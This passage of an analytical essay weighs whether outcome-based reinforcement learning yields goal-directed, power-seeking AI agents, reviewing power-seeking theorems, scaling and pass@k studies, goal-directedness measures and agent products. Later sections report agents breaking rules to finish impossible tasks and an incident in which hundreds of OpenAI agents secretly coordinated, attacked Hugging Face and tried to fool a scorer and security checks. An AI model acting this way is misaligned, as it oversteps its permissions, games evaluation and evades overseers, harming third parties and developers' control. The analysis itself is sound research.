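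Some evidence suggests that AI agents that adapt well also do better on long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested agents on simple exercises meant to isolate skills such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability exercise correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. The results are preliminary, and newer models tend to be better at most things, which would produce high correlations between many pairs of tests. The results also don't show whether an agent keeps its target after the task ends.

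Persistence does not have to come from rewarding outcomes, either. After his kart-racing network kept leaving the road, Stephane Ross let it drive while he pressed the buttons he would have pressed in its place, then retrained it on his corrections. Understanding AI reports that it could stay on the track after a few laps of this training. The network had learned by imitation alone to return to the middle of the road. Language models make too many kinds of mistakes for people to correct each one by hand, which is largely why developers turned to automatic rewards.

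A developer could also have reviewers rate each hour of an agent's work on how sensible it looked, even on a six-month project. The agent would then have less incentive to pursue the final result and more incentive to please the reviewer. This might be considerably safer, but it is unclear how much worse the agent would perform.

### Theorems about power

If training produces goals, instrumental convergence suggests that many of them would lead an agent to seek power. Some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines two of the best-known attempts and argues that neither shows that AI is likely to disempower humanity.

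Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that moves resources between them. They proved that an agent indifferent to a region will strip it of resources whenever this brings a gain elsewhere. An agent that cares somewhat about the region will still do this if the gain is large enough. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, since an agent that cared nothing about people would obviously treat them badly. The agent's designers presumably choose how much weight each region gets. If they gave a high weight to the region where people live, the agent would, by the same reasoning, move resources into it.

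Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions favour keeping options open. For example, an agent might have a choice between shutting down, which leads to one final state, and entering a room, where it can settle in any of three others. If each of the four states has a different reward, the highest is in the room in three-quarters of the possible arrangements, and in those the best policy avoids shutdown.

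Thorstad objects that developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, and that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. To show how much the proof depends on counting states, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the room, so by the same theorem most agents would choose to go there. Either a sophisticated agent would see through this trick, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, or developers have an easy way to make it harmless.

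He also objects that the mathematics in these models treats agents supposedly clever enough to overpower humanity as simple maximisers that don't weigh reasons against doing so. The agents also lack morals, he says, whereas a decent person isn't likely to harm an old lady just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

Thorstad's objections work well against the theorems, which describe optimal policies rather than the products of any particular training run. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, which would extend the results to trained systems, but Thorstad is right that this goes well beyond what they proved. His point about designers is less reassuring for outcome-based reinforcement learning, because if Turner is right about what reward does, developers don't choose a model's goal by choosing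 its reward. Thorstad himself distinguishes between what training rewards and what a model learns to optimise internally. Training might make some goals far more likely than others, but neither the theorems nor the objections show which.

### How much of the goals premise is left

The update rule supports a modest version of the goals premise. Rewarding results on long, varied tasks reinforces the steps that lead to them, so it should produce systems that keep working towards results on similar tasks. This is enough to support the argument that developers who want only better performance will get goal-directed behaviour as a by-product. It doesn't establish goal-directed cognition, let alone a goal that lasts from one task to the next or persists after an instruction to stop. Many of the fears about o1 depend on goals that persist in these ways.

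Developers also control most of the factors that drive the effect. A laboratory could use the same algorithm on short mathematics problems, without tools, and have much less reason to expect the model to become an agent. It could also limit the length of tasks, reward individual steps or spend less computing power on reinforcement learning. Each of these choices might make the model less useful, and the strength of a laboratory's incentive to train on long and varied tasks depends on how much they improve the model's abilities.

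## What scaling reinforcement learning has and has not achieved

R1-Zero's progress on the AIME supports the capability premise because it shows that outcome-based reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's scores. It is less clear how long scores keep rising as developers spend more, or whether a model with a higher score can solve problems that were previously out of its reach.

### The curve and its ceiling

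In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied how scores grow with training compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on math problems with checkable answers. They tested it every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems it had not trained on.

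The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, R_0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model's score starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with a steepness of 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. Only the ceiling comes from the paper. The model scores 0.455 after 10,000 GPU-hours, about 0.58 after 100,000, and about 0.61 after a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds nearly 13 percentage points and the second adds about 2.5.

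Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and extending the curve to 100,000. The model's later scores stayed close to the curve. A laboratory can use this method to estimate from a cheap run whether an expensive one is worth paying for.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe and the model. In one experiment, the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer fixed this and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Several popular refinements, such as changing the order of the training problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. So when scores level off in one run, reinforcement learning hasn't necessarily reached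 its limit.

Meta and others have described their results with a simpler log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R_0 + b log(C/C_ref),

where R_0 is now the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b sets the size of each gain. This can't hold forever. If we draw a log-linear curve through the example's scores at 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, it predicts 0.71 at a million and eventually passes 100%.

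Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by fitting both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continuing the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off, as the S-shaped curve predicts. The predictions worked well for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning, which matter more for agents. The test also covered a much smaller increase in compute than the tenfold increases laboratories are considering.

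### A small share of the training bill

Reinforcement learning at first accounted for a small share of the compute used to train reasoning models. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4.

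Starting from R1-Zero's share, a tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to 37.5% of pretraining compute and raise total training compute by about a third. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 375% and more than triple the total. The early gains therefore took little extra compute for any company that already had a good pretrained model, and it would have been surprising if every such company had passed them up. Whether to pursue later gains is a harder decision, especially if the model's performance is already close to levelling off.

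### Does the training add ability?

A higher score doesn't always mean a wider range of abilities. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 60% of its attempts but never solves the second. Its average single-attempt score rises from 2% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one could solve only the first.

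Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare base models, which had not yet undergone outcome-based reinforcement learning, with their trained versions. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark tested when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

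Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but causes it to lose some rare ones. They also measured the probability of the trained model's solutions under the base model, and found that these solutions resembled text the base model already tended to write. That check covered only two problems, so their conclusion depends mostly on the pass@k results.

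One objection to pass@k is that it gives credit for lucky answers. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a model with hundreds of attempts may reach it through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. According to Cheng and colleagues, Xumeng Wen and colleagues have since shown that judging the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison. Lucky answers probably explain part of the base models' advantage in mathematics, but they can't easily explain the same advantage in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

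A stronger reply is that the result depends on the training and the task. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Mingjie Liu and others in which prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve. In their own experiments, training on mathematics raised the single-attempt score on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the score with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The same training narrowed the model's range on the 2024 AIME. On a set of programming contest problems, adding some code to the training data reversed the direction of the change.

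Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that one model used before and after training, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers followed one that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts. On one programming question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model usually ran a faster search through sorted lists. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it looks, because a strategy that the base model used 5% of the time would still be absent from all 16 attempts about 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, changing how often a system picks its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves within a fixed number of attempts.

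Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) set out to widen that range in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The update rule implies that a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt, so the researchers looked for problems that a model could barely solve, or just failed to solve, in 256 attempts. They picked 20 of these, fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from a teacher, and then ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, the score with 256 attempts was on average 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below.

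The improvement was uneven. The new models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed to solve, but could no longer solve 38 that the base models could. For one of the five models, ordinary training gave better results on two of the three benchmarks. Because the teacher supplied solutions to problems that the model couldn't solve, reinforcement learning can't account for all of the improvement. The experiment is good evidence that developers can get past the limit Yue and colleagues found, but much weaker evidence that rewarding outcomes is enough on its own.

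### Borrowing a few tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find which specific changes make a trained model better. They compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, the base model averaged 10.00% with one attempt and the trained model averaged 19.32%.

The two models then wrote answers together. At each step, both ranked the possible next tokens. If their first choices agreed, the base model wrote the next token in its usual way. If they disagreed, the trained model's first choice went into the answer. The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, but these substitutions raised the score to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

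The joint answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so even at 4%, a typical one contained roughly 250 borrowed tokens, and the base model had to continue from each of them. Still, the base model wrote the other 96%, which suggests that it already had most of the skills needed to carry out a solution.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model start with the same word was enough on its own to recover 35% of the gain. The rest was harder to recover. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at set places in its answers, the base model's score fell to 4.48%. A pause in the wrong place seems to interrupt reasoning that was going well. The base model apparently lacked judgement about when to check, and reinforcement learning had supplied at least some of it.

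The trained model had learned useful choices, since the experiment needs it running at every step to supply the right tokens. But the experiment does not show that the trained model has reasoning the base model could never produce. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%, so the trained model's own range was no wider. The joint system solved 67.5%, though its lead over the base model could be chance.

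### Better reasoning or just more of it?

Trained models also write much longer answers. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the improvement comes from this extra reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Anthropic model that he assumed was its base. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then measured how far the base model fell below that line. This gap is the benefit of the training when both models write the same amount. He credited the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning. On hard mathematics problems, the total gain was 34 points, of which 6 came from better answers at the same length and 28 from reasoning that ran up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted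 for 82% of the gain on those problems, 63% on a set of difficult science questions, and 92% on a mock AIME.

These percentages come from one pair of models, and Ord acknowledges that he is assuming one was the base of the other. He also recognises that the 28 points depended on both the extra length and the training that taught the model to use it. Zhang and colleagues tried and failed to make a base model pause and reflect, which suggests that more text adds little without that training. Ord's split is therefore a good guide to who pays for the improvement and when, but it is a poor way to estimate how capable the model would have been without reinforcement learning.

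Ord asks whether the cost of running the best AI agents is growing faster than their time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If costs are growing faster, agents would become less competitive with human workers as they improved, and the commercial pressure to use them would weaken.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* responds that an agent may cost more simply because it is doing a larger task. If an agent does a one-hour task for $3 and a ten-hour task for $30, its cost has risen tenfold, but so has the cost of hiring a person. The agent becomes less competitive only if its cost rises as a share of the human cost. Elsewhere, Redwood Research estimates that share at roughly 3% for tasks that current frontier models complete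 half the time, and finds that it hasn't increased as models have improved. The estimate uses tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

Redwood Research's estimate includes only the cost of successful attempts. If half the attempts fail and the failures cost as much, each success still costs only about 6% of the human price, plus the cost of telling successes from failures. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly, and that Ord's work on agent costs covered only models that were the best available when they came out.

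This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that running costs will soon make agents uneconomic. It doesn't refute Ord's analysis of the three benchmarks or show how much of the improvement in agents came from reinforcement learning rather than better pretraining or scaffolds.

### If the ability was already there

If Yue and colleagues are mostly right that outcome-based reinforcement learning mainly brings out ability that pretraining has already created, a developer would find it hard to withhold that ability. Once a company had released a strong base model, others could add the reinforcement learning for a small fraction of what the company had spent on pretraining. A laboratory that released a base model but stopped at pretraining to prevent reasoning models would already have done most of the work of building one.

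But if the base model already has the ability, there may be other ways to elicit it. A developer could generate 256 attempts and keep one that passes a check. Zhang and colleagues' base model solved about 62% of the AIME problems at least once in 256 attempts, three times the share the trained model solved in a single attempt. No training step rewarded the base model for reaching a result, so the argument that such rewards create goals wouldn't apply. However, this method requires 256 attempts per problem, and checking an AIME answer requires having the correct answer already. The method is more realistic for the payroll program, where the tests exist before the repair does.

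Zhang and colleagues tried to get better answers without a checker by using power sampling, which favours whole answers to which the base model assigns especially high probability. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, depending on the model. On the AIME it gave no consistent gain. Distillation works much better, and Yue and colleagues found that it widened the range of problems a model could solve, which reinforcement learning had not done. However, their distilled model had learned from the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, so it still depended on earlier reinforcement learning.

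A developer who gave up outcome-based reinforcement learning in 2025 would therefore have kept some of the ability, at a higher cost and mainly on tasks with good automatic checks. That is a real alternative, but a company in a close race would be unlikely to choose it.

### From small mathematics models to agents

Most of the evidence about whether training adds ability comes from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, working on problems with a single checkable answer. None of these experiments compares a leading laboratory's agent before and after reinforcement learning. An agent receives new information as it works, such as an error message it couldn't have predicted. Yue and colleagues suggest that their trained models may have learned so little that was new partly because they lacked this kind of interaction, and they recommend training over many turns to overcome this limit.

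The difference between adding ability and bringing it out also matters less on long tasks. Suppose a software repair takes 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a base model gets each step right half the time. The model will complete the repair about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the repair about 36% of the time. A programmer could reasonably say that training added a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step, because the model almost never fixed her software before and now it sometimes does.

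Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the true numbers would be less extreme. But agents often can't make hundreds of attempts, because their actions have effects outside the computer. A company can discard 255 bad answers to a mathematics problem much more easily than it can reverse 255 incorrect payrolls. For long tasks of this kind, making a model capable mostly means making it reliable. The capability premise is correct in this practical sense, even if Yue and colleagues are right about what the base model could already do.

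## Agent products and goal-directed cognition

Reliable models make agents worth selling, and companies now sell them. This doesn't settle the goals premise, because "AI agents are here" can refer to agent products, to goal-directed behaviour or to goal-directed cognition, in which a model picks actions for their effect on an outcome. The claim about cognition is much harder to check than the other two. Anyone can check the claim about products by buying an agent, and a programmer could check the claim about behaviour by removing a library from her machine and watching what the agent does.

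### A predictor in a loop

Suppose a programmer puts a model fresh from pretraining in a scaffold and prompts it with the opening of a log in which an expert repairs payroll software. The model predicts the next line of the log, the scaffold runs any command in that line and adds the output, and the model predicts again. If a library is missing, an expert would usually install it, so the model will probably predict the install command. The system acts on its own and gets around an obstacle, but the model may have written the command only because it was the likely next line.

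The programmer could test this by making the log's author a careless beginner. A model that predicts well would make a beginner's mistakes, and the software would still fail its tests, but a model that chose commands for their effect on the tests would keep repairing the software as well as it could.

The expert's log is harder to interpret, because predicting an expert's plans well may involve some planning. Even then, the goal would come from the prompt, and the programmer could replace it by changing the prompt.

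A reasoning model without tools, such as the original R1, isn't an agent product because it takes no actions. Yet it may propose a repair, notice a flaw and look for another, which is goal-directed behaviour in text. This might come from a real search for a repair that works, or from well-practised habits such as writing "Wait" before checking a step. If R1 really is searching, it has goal-directed cognition without being an agent product.

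### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what an AI would need in order to seek power in the way that people fear, in the second essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem. He has in mind power sought as a means to something else, and his conditions on the AI's agency and motivation are roughly these:

1. Planning: the AI can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out.
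2. Planning-driven behaviour: these plans actually determine what it does.
3. Coherent execution: it sticks to a plan for long enough to complete it.
4. Rogue options: its search includes plans for gaining power in ways that nobody intended, and it understands the world well enough to see their benefits.
5. Concern for outcomes: it cares at least a little about causing certain results in the world.
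6. Patience: it cares about results far enough ahead to gain the power and then use it.

An AI that met all six might still behave well. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with an even chance of success. She might decide against it because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong or fears prison. Likewise, the AI would go rogue only if it preferred its best rogue option to its best alternative, given what it would have to do along the way and what would happen if it failed.

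Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the conditions. Planning is the clearest case, since coding agents routinely write plans and carry them out. Judging by behaviour, agents plausibly care about outcomes too, because developers train them to get results. But the predictor in the scaffold shows how a system could behave this way without caring about anything.

It is more doubtful that agent products are patient. Extra computers might help an agent with a coding task, but if the task is due in ten minutes, the agent has no time to steal them. Most agent products work on tasks that last minutes or hours, and finishing one doesn't require the agent to care what happens next year. Experiments are needed to show whether plans drive behaviour, whether agents stick to them and whether they consider rogue options.

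### Measuring pursuit of a goal

One approach avoids looking inside the system. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They compared two predictions. One assumes that the system acts at random, and the other assumes that it pursues a particular goal with some level of competence, β, and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision with n options, their measure is

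MEG = max over β of E[log p_β(action) − log(1/n)].

Here p_β is the probability that the goal-pursuer would take the action the system took, and E is the average over the system's behaviour. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. They also tested simulated agents on a small grid with a cliff. The scores fell towards zero as the agents moved more randomly. The scores also fell when the target was larger, because reaching an easy target is weaker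 evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

A mouse with a reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would also score 0.69, so MEG can't distinguish this reflex from planning. The difference might appear if someone put the cheese behind a wall, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system's score can change when its circumstances do. They suggest that inspecting a neural network's internals might eventually identify goals more reliably, but in 2024 they considered that research to be at an early stage.

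Goal-directedness is also hard to measure in language models. Any system that behaves consistently looks perfectly goal-directed if its own actions are treated as the goal, so scoring a chatbot on the text it writes would reveal very little. Researchers have to choose an outcome beyond the text, such as whether the payroll tests pass, and they may miss the one that matters.

### How hard models try

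Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that someone gives it. Their measure is

GD = (R − R_random) / (R_full − R_random),

where R is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_full is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 by doing its best.

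In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so it needed several to get a good estimate. To find R_full, the researchers tested how accurately the model measured a single block when that was its only job, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the model's real towers 17 cm, the model's score is 2/3.

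The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most clearly failed to use their full abilities on this task, though the shortfalls for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they might be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead without them, a small but clear example of a model stating a good plan and not acting on it.

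Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level it was capable of. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is a fairly stable trait of a model. A model with a low score may still have goals. For example, if its training rewarded short answers, it might take few measurements because it was pursuing brevity.

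These results cannot show whether outcome-based reinforcement learning makes models more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic measurement difficult. The researchers published their code, and running it on a single model before and after reinforcement learning would test the goals premise much more directly than comparing models that differ in many other ways. It would still measure only the pursuit of goals given in a prompt, not any goals the model already had.

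### Coherence over long tasks

An agent that pursued a goal of its own should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do this by running them at least 30 times on each question and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose an agent passes a software test in 60% of its attempts, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average squared error is 0.40. Its average score of 0.6 is 0.4 below the target of 1, so its squared bias is 0.16 and the remaining 0.24 is variance. Its error-incoherence is 0.24/0.40, or 60%.

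Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions could cause both longer reasoning and more scattered errors, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were still more incoherent.

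Larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As size increased, these models improved faster at identifying the target than at moving towards it consistently.

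These findings suggest that the models tested are weak at coherent execution. They are also some evidence that the models lack settled goals. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time, which would be surprising if it had a firm goal of staying switched on.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, supports this less well than it seems to because it describes only a system's errors. An agent that passes a test in 99% of attempts has an error-incoherence of 99%, even though it almost always reaches its goal, while an agent that always fails has an error-incoherence of zero, even if it fails for a different reason each time.

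The tasks also had well-defined targets. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the training objective poorly matches what developers want, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. An agent that always deleted the failing payroll test would be making such an error.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model moves through a vast range of possible states, and only a tiny fraction of all systems that do this pursue a fixed objective. This resembles the state-counting arguments about power that Thorstad criticised, and it has a similar problem, because developers don't choose models at random. Hägele and colleagues say that making a model pursue an objective takes considerable effort, but laboratories are making that effort.

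### When the permitted routes close

Agents that can't finish a task within the rules sometimes break them. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents tasks such as planning a trip without flights when only a flight could meet the deadline. The right response was to explain that the task was impossible. They report that agents tended to break the rule to complete the task, and that stronger reasoning made this worse because the models wrote justifications for the violation.

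This is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour. Jiang and Tang sometimes go further and describe the agents as consciously overriding the rules, but they also say the "pressure" in their title isn't a psychological state inside the model. Their experiment doesn't show whether the justifications caused the violations or merely accompanied them.

In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' messages and written reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

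OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way, and many of the agents involved had impossible tasks but still looked for ways to get a passing score. They had found a way to work out the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers reached this way. They put an enormous effort into fooling this scorer, but OpenAI wasn't using one.

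Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked. They had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. That interest was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they warn that the AI classifiers made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

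The attack shows that agents can consider rogue options and take them. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Ethical concerns led one agent to refuse to join and another to veto a social-engineering plan to email a real person, but Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

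### A lasting goal or a stubborn task?

The agents' conduct is consistent with pursuing a single task. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators, suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful for that. The agents' reasoning about deception fits this account. They often discussed how to fool the scorer or get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people.

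Some agents, however, gave up their own chances of success to help others. Several set up programs that would report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, when the information could no longer help them. Others tried experiments that, if unsuccessful, would almost certainly make them fail their own task. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do either.

But many of these agents thought they had lost their chance of passing, so they had little to lose by helping. One wrote that its "own utility" might already be near zero. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs removed its own program when it decided the program might make it fail. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, though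 the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

An agent that helps other agents is doing more than its own task, but it doesn't necessarily have a lasting goal. OpenAI's agents had also used unauthorised message boards during training since May, which suggests that the tendency to cooperate recurs across runs, but a learned habit could recur in the same way. Better evidence of a lasting goal would be a model that kept pursuing the same outcome across unrelated tasks, even when this didn't improve its score and no other agent had asked for help.

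The attack also shows that a project can persist even if no model has a lasting goal. One agent with little of its budget left sent its notes to a new agent with the same task and far more budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Much of the continuity came from the shared written record, as it does in a company whose employees come and go. Even if a developer ensured that no model kept its goal after its run ended, projects could still persist this way unless the developer also controlled what agents could leave for one another.

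The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary agent products. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that the investigators call highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The incident is still strong evidence that a leading laboratory can train models that pursue results far more persistently than their developers want.

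### If products are unavoidable but lasting goals are not

If nobody could have prevented agent products, but developers could still avoid giving them lasting goals of their own, then goal-directed AI would be inevitable in the sense of software that takes actions and works around obstacles. It wouldn't follow that AI systems will pursue their own aims for years or resist being switched off whenever that would interfere with those aims.

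Carlsmith expects agents that meet his conditions on agency and motivation, or something close to them, to be the default, because companies want AI that can do a week-long coding project or run a business. But he doesn't see a strong argument that unlimited patience is commercially useful, and he thinks many valuable tasks are short. If he is right, competition pushes companies much harder to build agents than to give them lasting goals. The pressure to give them lasting goals would grow if, for example, customers wanted agents to manage a company's growth over five years.

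Lasting goals could also arise by accident. A model trained to avoid causing harm might also learn to minimise harm in the distant future, and the available measures of goal-directedness might not reveal this. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. An agent with long-term goals could therefore look very similar to one with only short-term goals.

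Even if developers can't prevent every lasting goal, they can influence whether power-seeking is attractive to an agent. Carlsmith compares this to preventing theft, which people do both by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making it difficult. He is much less sure that advanced agents will prefer to go rogue than that they will be able to. Much of the classic argument assumes an AI that could take over the world very easily, with many ways to do it and little reason to fear failure. Developers and governments can try to prevent any system from reaching that position, even if they can't keep agents off the market.

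Avoiding lasting goals would not make agent products safe. The Hugging Face attack may have required only persistence at a task, so a company that sells agents has to limit what they can access and whom they can contact, whatever their goals are.

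## Why every leading laboratory built agents

Between October 2024 and the end of 2025, rival AI companies in the United States and China released agent products. Their shared choice suggests that they may have had no good alternative, though the strength of this evidence depends on whether they chose independently.

### From computer use to always-on agents

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced that developers could have Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. A few companies were already trying it on tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps. It wasn't very good yet. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, Claude scored 14.9% working from screenshots, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) followed three months later with an agent that used its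 own web browser to run errands such as ordering groceries.

Coding agents came next. OpenAI (2025) trained the model behind its cloud-based Codex with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. Codex runs tests repeatedly until they pass. Anthropic's Claude Code asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can turn on automatic approval (Staufer, Feng et al., *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 2026).

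By 2026 OpenAI was selling agents that worked for much longer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, which can spend hours on a project across a user's apps and files. Mediasat's *OpenAI сообщила о более чем 100 млн платных пользователей ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents called dots, which run all the time and act on their own initiative. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now sends users of that discontinued product to ChatGPT Work. Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions* reports that OpenAI plans to bring Work into regular chat, after Anthropic put Claude's chat and its Cowork agent on one screen in September 2026.

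| Product | First release | What it may do without approval | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer use | 22 October 2024 (beta for developers) | Click, type and move the cursor through long tasks | By September 2026, Claude's chat and Cowork agent shared a screen |
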